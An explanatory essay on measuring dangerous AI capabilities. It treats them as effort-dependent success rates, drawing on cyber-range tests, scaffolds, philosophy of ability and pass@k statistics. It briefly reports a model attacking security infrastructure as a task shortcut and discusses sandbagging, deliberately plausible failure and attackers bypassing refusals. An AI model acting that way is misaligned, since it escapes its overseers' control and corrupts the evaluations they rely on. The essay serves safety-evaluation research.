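# Dangerous AI capability: a property of the model or a success rate that depends on effort?

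## What does it mean to say that an AI model has a dangerous capability?

A dangerous capability is the ability of an AI system to do, or help someone do, something that could cause severe harm. Examples include breaking into computer networks and giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. AI companies and some governments test new models for such abilities, usually before release, and the results affect how closely a company guards a model and whom it lets use it. The tests produce a success rate, the share of attempts that succeed, but safety policies tend to treat a capability as something a model either has or lacks.

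Suppose a laboratory tells a model to take over an entire simulated company network, and runs the exercise 100 times from the same starting position. The model succeeds twice and gets stuck partway in the other 98 runs. Can it break into a company network? It did so twice, but anyone who hired a person with that record would say the person could not do the job.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks whose weaknesses form a chain of steps. The attacker starts with a foothold in the network. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting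 off alarms. AISI therefore concluded that the model was capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks, and declined to say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

### Why the same model succeeds once and fails the next time

A language model produces text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. At each step, the software turns the model's output into a probability for each candidate token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. This process, called sampling, is the usual reason the same question gets different answers, as Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Even at temperature zero, where the software always picks the most likely token, runs can differ. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) attributes this to rounding in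 the arithmetic, parallel processing and the way servers batch requests together.

The differences may not matter in a short chat, but they matter a great deal for an agent, a system that takes many actions in a row and reacts to the results, because each choice changes the situation in which the model makes the next one. Bjarnason and colleagues ran three models ten times each on 500 software-repair tasks, under varied settings, for 60,000 runs in all. Runs on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then reached different solutions. An unchanged system's average score over all 500 tasks varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run. Scores on single tasks vary much more. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents that operate business software, one model scored 0.80 on an expense-reimbursement task in one run and 0.10 in another.

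A model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer it needs a scaffold, which is software that turns the text into commands, runs them and feeds back the results. The scaffold also gives the model tools, memory and a procedure for working through a task. A test of network intrusion therefore always measures a model inside a scaffold, and the choice of scaffold can affect the result more than random variation between runs does. Devstral-2, one of the models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested, resolved 63.5% of the tasks in the team's own minimal scaffold and 34.9% in a scaffold with more features. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) compared three models on 15 retail tasks and found that their ranking also depended on the scaffold, though with so few tasks the noise between runs was about as large as the effect.

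An evaluation here means a systematic test of what a model does. Whoever runs one has to choose a task, a scaffold, a budget, a number of attempts and a rule for what counts as success. Several of these are part of effort, meaning what an actor puts into a task, including attempts, computation, money, time and skill. Effort also affects results. AISI found that on its ranges, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and the person running the model needed no special skill to get the gain. The figure of 2 in 100 therefore depends on the budget and scaffold used, even when they aren't stated.

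### Capability and propensity

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) distinguishes capability, which is what a system can do, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. The two can change in opposite directions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's Astra model was much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at finding and exploiting security flaws. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks with a possible shortcut, which was to attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing the assigned work. In these tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, with its production safeguards off, attempted the shortcut 56% of the time, while Astra never did.

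Capability and propensity also affect success differently. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) treats capability as something that never lowers a system's chance of success at a given task as it increases. A propensity, however, can be too strong or too weak. For example, when choosing between a safe small prize and a risky large one, a system does badly if it is reckless or if it is so averse to risk that it always takes the small prize. Success is most likely when the propensity falls within a range that depends on the task.

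A safety assessment needs to cover both a model's dangerous capabilities and its propensity to use them. The capabilities show what harm is possible, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) adds that judging how likely the harm is requires examining the propensity. When a person deliberately misuses a model, much of the intent comes from the person, and the relevant propensity is the model's tendency to refuse.

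Propensity can also distort the results of a capability test. In some of the 98 failed intrusions, the model might have refused the task. In others, it might have been sandbagging, which means performing below its ability on a test, possibly to avoid restrictions. An evaluator who counts these runs as inability mistakes a tendency for a lack of ability, and the result will be misleading once somebody finds a way around the refusals.

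### How tests of dangerous capability entered safety policy

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, a group from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and research institutes, set out the approach in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023). They started from the premise that general-purpose models pick up abilities in training that their developers neither intended nor foresaw, so developers have to look for the harmful ones. They used "extreme risks" to mean harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. They listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation, which is a model's ability to copy itself and keep itself running outside its developer's control.

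Shevlane and colleagues proposed two families of tests. Dangerous-capability evaluations would test how far a model could cause extreme harm, and alignment evaluations would test whether it had the propensity to do so. Developers would use the results to decide whether to continue a training run, whether and how to release a model, what to tell outsiders and how to secure the system against theft. As a rule of thumb, they would treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it or its own aims went wrong. They would then need evidence that such a model behaved well before releasing it.

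ARC Evals, a team at the non-profit Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude for self-proliferation before their wider release. By the end of 2025, twelve developers had published safety policies. METR, which grew out of ARC Evals, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One common element is the capability threshold, a level of dangerous capability at which the developer requires stronger safeguards. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) record in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

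### Two readings of "can"

Thresholds are usually defined by what a model "can" do. In OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), for instance, the company's "Critical" level includes models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. The definition doesn't specify a success rate, number of attempts or budget. This makes it easy to think of a capability as a property that a model either has or lacks, and that tests reveal.

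This reading fits the distinction that philosophers and linguists draw between competence and performance. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) applies it to AI, defining competence as possession of a capability and performance as its successful display. The model in the example then has the capability, because two displays are enough, and the 98 failures are only occasions when it did not display it. The history of GPT-3 supports this view. Shevlane and colleagues recall that the model had been in use for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason in steps could significantly increase its performance. The model had not changed, so it is natural to say that it had the ability all along. A success can also be much stronger evidence than a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, considers a test that wrongly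 reports a success with probability ε. A reproduced success on that test multiplies the odds that the model is capable, as against incapable under any procedure, by 1/ε, which is 100 if ε is 1%. A failure barely changes the odds when even a capable model rarely succeeds.

But sampling gives almost every string of tokens some probability, however tiny. If one success under some set of conditions is enough, then nearly every model can do nearly everything that text can do, and so can a program that types at random. Defenders of this reading therefore have to add that success must be frequent enough or take little enough effort, which means they are describing a success rate.

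On the rival reading, a capability claim is a claim about the probability of success under stated conditions, and means little without them. Kaur states that the success rate observed in a test is not a property of the model, because it also depends on the procedure for eliciting the behaviour, the scoring rule, the assumed threat and the sampling method. Changing any of these can change the rate while the model stays the same. The glossary of Bengio and colleagues likewise defines capabilities as what a system can do, and how competently, "in specific conditions". On this view, asking whether a model can do something without giving the conditions is like asking whether a drug works without naming the dose. A complete answer would be "2 in 100, in this scaffold, with this budget". However, such an answer doesn't settle whether the model has a dangerous capability, and a real attacker's conditions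 seldom match the laboratory's.

Psychometrics, the science of measuring mental abilities, shows that one can keep an underlying property and still get probabilities out. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues start from a standard model in that field, item response theory, in which the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the task and a says how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. When θ equals b, the chance is one half. Put a = 1 and P = 0.02, and θ comes out about 3.9 units below b. The model in the example has a definite level of ability for this task, and one more unit would take it from 2% to about 5%. Nowhere on that slope is there a natural point where "cannot" turns into "can". Only if a grew without limit would the curve become a step, with certain failure on one side and certain success on the other,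 and then the yes-or-no reading would be literally true. Agents that finish a task in one run and botch it in the next are not on a step.

### Chance and ignorance

"We are not sure whether the model can do it" may express either of two kinds of uncertainty that risk analysts distinguish. Aleatory uncertainty is treated as chance variation between trials. Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing a fact or the value of a quantity. *The use of multiple models within an organisation* (2020) gives the example of a coin, where the result of a single toss is aleatory and doubt about whether the coin is fair is epistemic. Earthquake hazard analysts have long separated the two, and the National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* calls this separation a fundamental aspect of one leading method.

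Even if we knew that the model's success rate was 2%, the outcome of the next run would still be uncertain, which is called aleatory uncertainty. Uncertainty about the rate itself is epistemic, and more runs reduce it. Two successes in 100 runs are compatible, by the usual 95% standard, with a true rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 7%. Another 900 runs at the same frequency would narrow that range to roughly 1.2% to 3.1%.

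Published results often rest on far fewer runs. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the model succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at "The Last Ones", and in a later round of testing by AISI it succeeded in 3 of 10. Chance could easily produce that difference. In the same round, a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for the earlier one. Two systems with an identical success rate of 45% would differ by three or more successes in 10 attempts each about a quarter of the time, so this comparison alone is weak evidence of progress. The newer version also finished a second range that no model had completed before, which is better evidence.

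A laboratory could run the same test 100,000 times and measure the success rate very precisely, yet still not know how often the same model would succeed for a more patient or more skilled operator. The model might succeed in 2% of attempts with the scaffold tested and in 30% with a better one. Finding out takes elicitation, the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, scaffolds, computing budget or further training.

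The analyst partly decides which uncertainty to treat as chance and which as missing knowledge. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call an uncertainty epistemic if the modeler sees a way to reduce it, and aleatory if not. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) likewise argues that a finer analysis can treat as missing knowledge what another treats as chance. When an AI model's outputs are sampled, for example, an engineer who controlled the random numbers and every detail of the arithmetic could in principle predict each intrusion attempt, but an evaluator who controls neither has good reason to treat the variation as chance. The distinction hardly matters for one attempt, because both kinds of uncertainty combine into a single probability. It matters more over many attempts, because luck tends to even out while a mistake about the success rate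 affects every attempt.

If a risk estimate records a capability as yes or no, an AI model that succeeds in 2 of 100 attempts either counts the same as one that succeeds every time or is left out. An estimate that uses the success rate must also account for how many attempts an attacker would make and with what resources. Instead of a single figure, a risk model may therefore need an effort-response curve, which gives the probability of success as a function of effort.

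## Does a capability belong to the model alone or to the model and its use?

Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers that determine how probable each next token is after any given text. Changing the scaffold doesn't change the weights, but it can change the success rate a great deal. Devstral-2, for instance, resolved nearly twice as many software-repair tasks in one scaffold as in another. This raises the question of whether the ability to repair software belongs to Devstral-2 alone or to Devstral-2 and the scaffold together. Philosophers have long argued over a similar question about people and objects, and their accounts differ on whether a model has an ability if it succeeds rarely, or only in the right scaffold.

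### Glass that never breaks

A vase can be fragile without ever breaking. Fragility is a disposition, a property defined by how a thing would respond to certain conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* points out that a vase's owner hopes those conditions never arise. A dangerous capability could also be a disposition. A model might be able to take over a company network even though nobody has ever asked it to.

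In *Finkish Dispositions*, the philosopher David Lewis rejects the simplest analysis of fragility, that a thing is fragile if it would break when struck, and credits the refutation to C. B. Martin. A glass that would turn to steel just before a hammer reached it is fragile now, but it would not break if struck. A glass stuffed with packaging would also survive the blow, although it is as fragile as ever. Philosophers call the transformation a fink and the packaging a mask. In AI, a filter that blocks a model's harmful outputs before they reach the user is a mask, and a company that would retrain its model at the first sign of misuse would be acting as a fink.

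*Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* states Lewis's repaired version of the analysis, in which a thing has a disposition if some intrinsic property of it would produce the response, as long as the thing kept that property. This suits language models because their weights are internal and stay the same from one use to the next. The repair also handles the glass that turns to steel, because that glass would have lost its brittle structure. But the packed glass keeps its structure and still survives, so we have to specify that the blow must land on bare glass. We also have to specify the force of the blow, because nearly any solid object breaks under a heavy enough hammer, and we call only some of them fragile.

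### Trying and failing

According to the conditional analysis, the traditional account of human ability, someone is able to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Abilities*, 2010). There are well-known counterexamples in both directions. Keith Lehrer imagined a person with a pathological aversion to red sweets who would take one if they chose to, but is incapable of choosing to, so it seems wrong to say that they can. And a good golfer who tries an easy putt and misses surely had the ability to make it. Some philosophers have responded by treating an ability as a disposition to do something when one tries, but Vetter and Jaster (2017) argue in *Dispositional accounts of abilities* that this version has some of the same problems.

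A model that takes over a simulated network in 2 of 100 runs fails in the other 98, like the golfer who missed the putt, except that the golfer usually makes it. If we apply the conditional analysis to each run separately, the model was able to take over the network in two runs and unable to in the other 98, even though the weights, scaffold and network were the same in every run and only the random sampling differed.

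A defender can reply that the analysis covers only specific abilities, meaning what someone can do on a given occasion. A trained tennis player who is miles from a court, with no racket, lacks the specific ability to serve but keeps the general one. A model without a tool for running commands is in much the same situation. The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin makes a related distinction between narrow abilities, which depend only on someone's internal constitution, and wide abilities, which also depend on the surroundings. Two copies of the same weights must have the same narrow abilities, but their wide abilities differ if one copy runs in a better scaffold. Given these distinctions, both answers to the question about Devstral-2 can be right. The distinctions don't specify how often a model has to succeed to have either kind of ability.

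Other philosophers treat ability as a kind of possibility, so that a person can do something if they do it in at least one possible situation of the right sort. Anthony Kenny objected that a hopeless darts player may hit the bullseye once in a lifetime and still be unable to hit it. Mandelkern describes two conflicting intuitions, that doing a thing proves one able to do it and that ability requires control. A model that succeeds in two of 100 attempted intrusions has the ability by the first intuition but not by the second. Its successes are unlikely to be flukes like the darts player's, because taking over a whole network requires many correct steps in order, and a program without the relevant skills would practically never complete them all. They are good evidence that the model has those skills but applies them unreliably.

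### What it means for a model to try

Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapt the conditional analysis to AI. They take a model to be its weights and architecture, and treat everything around it, including the prompt, sampling method and scaffold, as background conditions. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds when it "tries".

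A model is trying to do a task, in this sense, if that aim best explains its output. This requires no will or consciousness. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 to every question, then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but the model was following the instruction, not adding. Harding and Sharadin propose to detect such cases by varying the input. A model that is adding should change its answer when 24 replaces 23, and keep it when the word "plus" replaces the symbol. The evaluator discards outputs that fail this check and measures how often the rest are correct.

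The check matters because high scores can mislead. The language model BERT did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from given premises, largely through shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. It did worse on examples that researchers wrote so that the shortcuts would give wrong answers.

An agent is harder to check than a calculator. The test relies on the same question getting the same answer, but two runs of an agent on the same network soon diverge even when nothing is changed. For example, an evaluator would have to move the network's weak point to another machine and compare many runs before and after to see whether the attacks followed it. Harding and Sharadin also accept that behaviour alone may not show what a model's output is aimed at, and that evaluators may have to examine the model's internal workings. A model that deliberately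 failed in a plausible way would be especially hard to assess.

Even so, the idea of trying separates two things that a success rate mixes together. Suppose that in 40 of the 100 intrusion runs the model refused, or did something else entirely. It then tried 60 times and succeeded twice, and the overall rate is a product:

2% ≈ 60% (how often it tries) × 3.3% (how often it succeeds when it tries)

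In Harding and Sharadin's analysis, showing a model worked examples helps get it to attempt the right task, while prompting it to reason step by step makes an attempt more likely to succeed. Safety training mostly reduces how often a model attempts harmful tasks and leaves its underlying ability in place. This is one reason evaluators train models further to look for hidden ability.

The reliability requirement rules out the program that types at random, which Harding and Sharadin call UNIFORM. A 3.3% success rate isn't reliable in any ordinary sense either, so the model in the example does not qualify under the conditions tested. But the account requires only that *some* conditions make the model reliable. If the same model succeeded in 90% of its attempts in a better scaffold, it would have the capability, and would already have had it during the original tests. It is therefore very hard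 to show that a model lacks a capability, since nobody can try every scaffold.

If the background conditions can include a scaffold, they could include one that restarts the intrusion each time it fails, up to 200 times. If each attempt independently had a 2% chance of success, the intrusion would succeed about 98% of the time. It is unclear whether this would make the model reliable or only mean that a simple loop reliably finds its rare successes. Harding and Sharadin suggest that evaluators should treat a feature as part of the model if it stays fixed across all evaluations, and that very complex scaffolding creates a new model. They regard the model's boundary as largely a matter of convention. If so, the same weights may count as one model or several, depending on how people test them.

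### Ability as a proportion of situations

In *Agents' Abilities*, Jaster (2020) defines a person as having an ability if they succeed in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which they intend to. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate and distinguishes it from a track record, which is the share of actual attempts that succeeded. A track record is only evidence about the modal success rate. For example, two successes in 100 runs is a track record, while the modal success rate also covers runs that nobody carried out, possibly on other networks and in other scaffolds.

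This doesn't require AI models to have intentions. Jaster extends the account to things like toasters by replacing the intention with a trigger, meaning anything to which the right response counts as a success. A toaster is able to toast because it does so in enough of the situations where someone puts bread in it. For a model, the trigger could be the operator's instruction, in which case a refusal counts as a failure and the rate in the example is 2 in 100. If only genuine attempts count, as on Harding and Sharadin's account, the rate is 2 in 60. The second figure is the better guide for a safety assessment if attackers can get around the refusals.

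Since a proportion can be higher or lower, ability becomes a matter of degree. A forecaster who is right nine times in ten is better at predicting the weather than one who is right half the time. The quality of a performance can also matter, and Jaster sketches a score, mR + nA, where R is reliability, A is quality, and m and n are weights that depend on the context. Usually only reliability counts for an archer, while the quality of a network intrusion might include speed and stealth.

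Whether someone has an ability outright then depends on the context in two ways. First, the context sets the cutoff. A person who can barely steer may truthfully claim to be able to drive if the job is to move a car across an empty car park, but not if it is to cross a crowded city. Second, the context determines which situations are relevant. In one of Jaster's examples, Fred has trained to do handstands but has a broken arm. He can do a handstand if the question is about his strength and balance, but not if we count only situations in which his arm is broken.

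A model that needs a particular scaffold is like Fred. With a poor scaffold held fixed, it lacks the ability. If the scaffold may vary, whether the model has the ability depends on how much weight each scaffold gets. Suppose the model succeeds in 2% of attempts with a common scaffold and 30% with a better one. If a tenth of all attempts use the better scaffold, the overall success rate is 4.8%, and if half do, it is 16%. Jaster acknowledges a technical version of this problem. There are usually infinitely many relevant situations, so counting them gives no meaningful proportion, and the account needs some way to weight different sets of situations. In a safety assessment, choosing those weights amounts to judging who will use the model and how.

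It may seem strange that what someone can do should depend on who is talking about it, a worry the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports about a related theory. Jaster's comparison with the word "tall" helps here. A child who is tall for a kindergarten may be short for a basketball team, but the child's height is the same. Similarly, changing the standard for "able" does not change the success rate in each scaffold.

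Machine-learning researchers have arrived at similar definitions. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern of behaviour over groups of similar test items, and warns against reading a single failure as a lack of capability. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two cutoffs on the probability of solving a task. The task is practically impossible for the model below a tiny value ε, and the model can solve it reliably above a value δ. If δ is 50%, a 2% success rate falls between the two cutoffs. But the definition allows any δ above 0 and up to 1, and the same model would be capable if δ were 1%.

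### Competence and a hidden trait

Noam Chomsky distinguished linguistic competence from performance in 1965. A tired speaker may produce a garbled sentence and still know the grammar. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, applies the distinction to machines and asks which of their odd mistakes show a real lack of capacity and which are only superficial.

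Some of the conditions that affect a model's test results are clearly superficial. Harding and Sharadin cite an experiment in which changing how software split the input into tokens significantly improved language models' results on a set of abstract puzzles. They also conclude that a fair comparison may have to give each model the conditions in which it does best, because identical conditions can hold one model back more than another.

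The distinction is less helpful for scaffolds. If a model fails a long task because it loses track of earlier steps, but succeeds with a scaffold that keeps notes, it is unclear whether the scaffold revealed an ability or added one. A note-keeping scaffold seems closer to the glasses that let a short-sighted person drive. A scaffold that contains a ready-made attack plan is closer to a taxi, since nobody would credit the passenger with the driver's skill. Many real scaffolds fall somewhere in between.

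In item response theory, a model's ability can stay fixed while its success rate changes from one scaffold to the next. With a = 1 in the theory's formula, the model that succeeds 2% of the time could have ability θ = 0 and face a task of difficulty b = 3.89. If a better scaffold makes the task easier, lowering b to 0.85, the chance of success rises to 30% while θ remains 0.

But the formula depends only on the difference between θ and b. If θ had risen to 3.04 while b stayed at 3.89, the chance would also be 30%. We can't tell from one model's results on one task whether the scaffold made the task easier or the model more able. If the scaffold helps several models by the same amount on this scale, it makes sense to say that it lowered the difficulty. The formula also implies that a model with a higher θ has a better chance than one with a lower θ on every task and in every scaffold. If the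 changes in ranking in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* are more than noise, a single θ for each model cannot describe the results, and evaluators need a separate value for each combination of model and scaffold.

### What the weights settle

There is a good argument that capability belongs to the model. Once training ends, the weights fix a success rate for every combination of prompt, scaffold, budget, target and sampling method, including combinations nobody has thought of. UNIFORM would fail even in the best scaffold available, so the scaffold alone can't explain success. A thief who copied the weights would also acquire all of the model's possible responses and could run it without the developer's filters. Harding and Sharadin similarly say that with a perfect filter, the deployed system lacks the general ability but the model keeps it.

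Testing a model in one scaffold can tell us something about the same weights in another, and the theft of weights is a cause for concern. Both facts are hard to explain if capability belongs only to the combination of model and scaffold, because each new scaffold would then create an entirely separate capability.

The weights fix the model's success rate under each set of conditions, but those rates don't settle whether the model is capable. Two evaluators could agree on every rate and still disagree about whether the model can break into company networks. One might consider only the conditions a novice could set up and require success in half of all attempts. The other might consider the conditions an expert team could set up and count a 2% success rate as enough. More testing would not resolve their disagreement, because they are applying different standards to the same facts.

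For a dangerous capability, the relevant rows are those that a plausible attacker could bring about, including rows without the developer's safeguards if the attacker could remove them. Developers and regulators choose the cutoff when they write a capability threshold, and it should depend on how much harm a success would do. Harding and Sharadin allow for this. With hate speech, for example, they accept that even one set of conditions under which a model writes it can be reason enough to worry.

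## How does the chance of success grow with the number of attempts?

An attacker who can restart a failed intrusion needs only one attempt to work. Let p be the model's per-attempt success rate, so that one attempt fails with probability 1 − p. If the attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't change the odds of another, two attempts both fail with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case at least one succeeds, so the chance of success within k attempts is

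1 − (1 − p)^k

For a model with p = 1%, this gives:

| Attempts (k) | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 69 | 50% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 300 | 95.1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, each one multiplies the chance of having failed so far by 0.99, so every 69 attempts cut it in half. A hundred attempts produce one success on average, but 37% of the time they produce none. For any small chance of success p, about 1/p attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and about 3/p give 95%. A model that is ten times less likely to succeed on each attempt needs about ten times as many attempts to reach the same overall chance.

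The formula applies to one task with a fixed success rate. Most tests contain many tasks with different success rates, and attempts at the same task sometimes repeat the same errors. Either problem can make the formula's estimate badly wrong.

### Estimating success within k attempts

Machine-learning researchers call the chance of success within k attempts pass@k. Nobody knows p in advance, so an evaluator makes n attempts, counts c successes and estimates pass@k. The obvious method, putting c/n in place of p in the formula, is biased, as Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) point out in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*. This means that the average estimate over many repeats of the test differs from the true value. Suppose p is 50% and the evaluator makes two attempts to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 75%. A quarter of the time both attempts fail and the estimate is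 0. Half the time one succeeds and the estimate is 75%, and a quarter of the time both succeed and it is 100%. The average estimate is 62.5%, which is too low.

Chen and colleagues use this estimator instead:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the evaluator's n attempts, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n − c failures. The fraction is therefore the share of groups of k attempts that contain no success. In the example with two attempts, the estimates become 0%, 100% and 100%, and their average, weighted by how likely each outcome is, is the correct 75%.

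In its first result on "The Last Ones", Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten attempts and 21 ways to choose two of the seven failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 21/45, or 53%. For pass@5 it is 1 − 21/252, or 92%. For pass@8 it is 100%, because any eight of the ten attempts include a success. But a model with a true success rate of 30% would still fail eight times in a row about 6% of the time. An unbiased estimate from ten runs can be far off, and the method can't estimate pass@k when k is greater than n.

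Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 short programming problems, making 200 attempts at each. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems in one attempt and 70.2% within 100. For a smaller version of Codex, the best temperature was 0.2 for one attempt and 0.8 for 100, because a higher temperature makes sampling more random and the attempts more varied. An evaluator who chooses the best settings for one attempt will therefore tend to underestimate what the model can do in 100.

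### Two models that both score 1%

Suppose two models take a test of 100 tasks. The first has a 1% chance of solving each task on any attempt. The second always solves one task and never solves the other 99. With one attempt per task, both score 1% on average. With 100 attempts per task, the first should solve about 63 tasks, while the second still solves one.

Less extreme differences between tasks have a similar effect. If half the tasks have a rate of 2% and the other half have a rate of zero, the average is again 1%. After 100 attempts, the model will solve about 87% of the first half and none of the second, or 43% overall. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that putting an average rate into the formula gives an upper limit on coverage, the share of tasks with at least one success, and that a model reaches this limit only if every task has the same rate. Since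 coverage also can't fall below the single-attempt score, a model that averages 1% could solve anywhere from 1% to 63% of tasks in 100 attempts.

### Succeeding every time

A company that uses an AI agent to handle refunds cares more about whether the agent gets every refund right than whether it can get one right. In *τ-bench*, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) therefore introduced pass^k, the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. If attempts at a single task are independent and each succeeds with probability p, pass^k equals p^k. The unbiased estimate from c successes in n attempts is C(c, k) / C(n, k).

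In Yao and colleagues' tests, an agent dealt with simulated customers under a company's rules. An attempt counted as a success only if the company's database ended up exactly right and the customer received the necessary information. OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of single attempts at the retail tasks, but it succeeded in all eight attempts on only about 25% of the tasks. That is poor reliability, but if its success rate had been 61% on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. Its success rate must therefore have been high on some tasks and very low on others. For a given average success rate, such differences between tasks reduce pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, but increase pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

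Newer models show how much a single-attempt score can hide. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, tested 18 models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a hotel booking or updating an insurance claim, with 20 attempts at each. Four of the models did as follows:

| Model | Success in one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 20 | Tasks solved all 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
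| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 79.1% | 47.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 71.0% | 45.6% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 93.9% | 13.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 89.4% | 7.5% |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 are nearly equal on one attempt. But on three-quarters of the tasks, GPT-6 Astra either succeeded in all 20 attempts or failed in all 20, so retrying rarely helped. Kimi-K3 had such uniform results on only a fifth of the tasks. It solved almost everything eventually and little of it dependably. (The last column uses the unbiased estimate. Li and colleagues report 46.9% for GPT-6 Astra and 17.6% for Kimi-K3, because their method gives partial credit for tasks that a model solved, say, 19 times.)

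Even Claude Opus 5, which had the best record of the 18, was fully dependable on fewer than half of the tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a similar gap for a GPT-5 agent that operates a desktop computer. The agent solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten attempts and about 36% all ten times. *Key Findings*, from a Princeton project that tracks the reliability of agents, also reports a substantial gap for every model the project tested.

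### Why average failure can fall slowly

Most tests contain tasks with many different success rates. A common way to describe them is the Beta distribution, a family of curves over the values from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers, α and β, set the shape, and the share of tasks with rates near p is proportional to

p^(α − 1) × (1 − p)^(β − 1)

The average rate is α/(α + β). If α is small, many tasks have rates very close to zero.

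To find the average chance that k attempts all fail, we weight each task's (1 − p)^k by the share of tasks with that rate and add up the results. Multiplying the expression above by (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of (1 − p) by k, so the sum has the same form as before with β + k in place of β:

average failure = B(α, β + k) / B(α, β)

Here B(α, β) is the beta function, the total area under the first expression between p = 0 and p = 1. When α = 1 and β = 99, the average success rate per attempt is 1%, and the average chance that all k attempts fail is exactly 99/(99 + k). For any α and β, the average chance of failure is close to a constant times k^(−α) once k is large. This is a power law, so multiplying the number of attempts by ten divides the chance of failure by the same factor, 10^α, each time.

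After k attempts at each task, a model will have solved nearly all the tasks with success rates well above 1/k and almost none of those with rates well below it, so the unsolved tasks are roughly those with rates under 1/k. In a Beta distribution, the share of tasks with rates below a small value x is proportional to x^α, so the share below 1/k is proportional to k^(−α). The chance of failing every attempt at a given task still falls exponentially with k, but the tasks that remain unsolved are increasingly hard.

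The table compares four models with the same 1% average rate:

| Attempts per task | Every task at 1% | Beta, α = 1, β = 99 | Beta, α = 0.1, β = 9.9 | One task always, 99 never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% | 7.0% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 50% | 22% | 1% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 91% | 37% | 1% |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 99% | 50% | 1% |

The first three models are hard to tell apart after ten attempts but very different after 1,000. Bay and Yearick explain that halving the failures takes a fixed number of extra attempts under an exponential decline, but 2^(1/α) times as many attempts under a power law. For large k, that means twice as many attempts when α is 1 and about a thousand times as many when α is 0.1. If the AI model has no chance on some tasks, coverage levels off below 100% however many attempts it makes.

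### Ten thousand attempts at a problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts improved the results of the models of the time. They ran two Llama-3 models 10,000 times on each problem in four sets: school mathematics (GSM8K), harder competition mathematics (MATH), formal proofs that a computer can check, and competitive programming (CodeContests). They later tested smaller models on two of these sets. On a fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, which consists of real software bugs, they gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct 250 attempts per problem.

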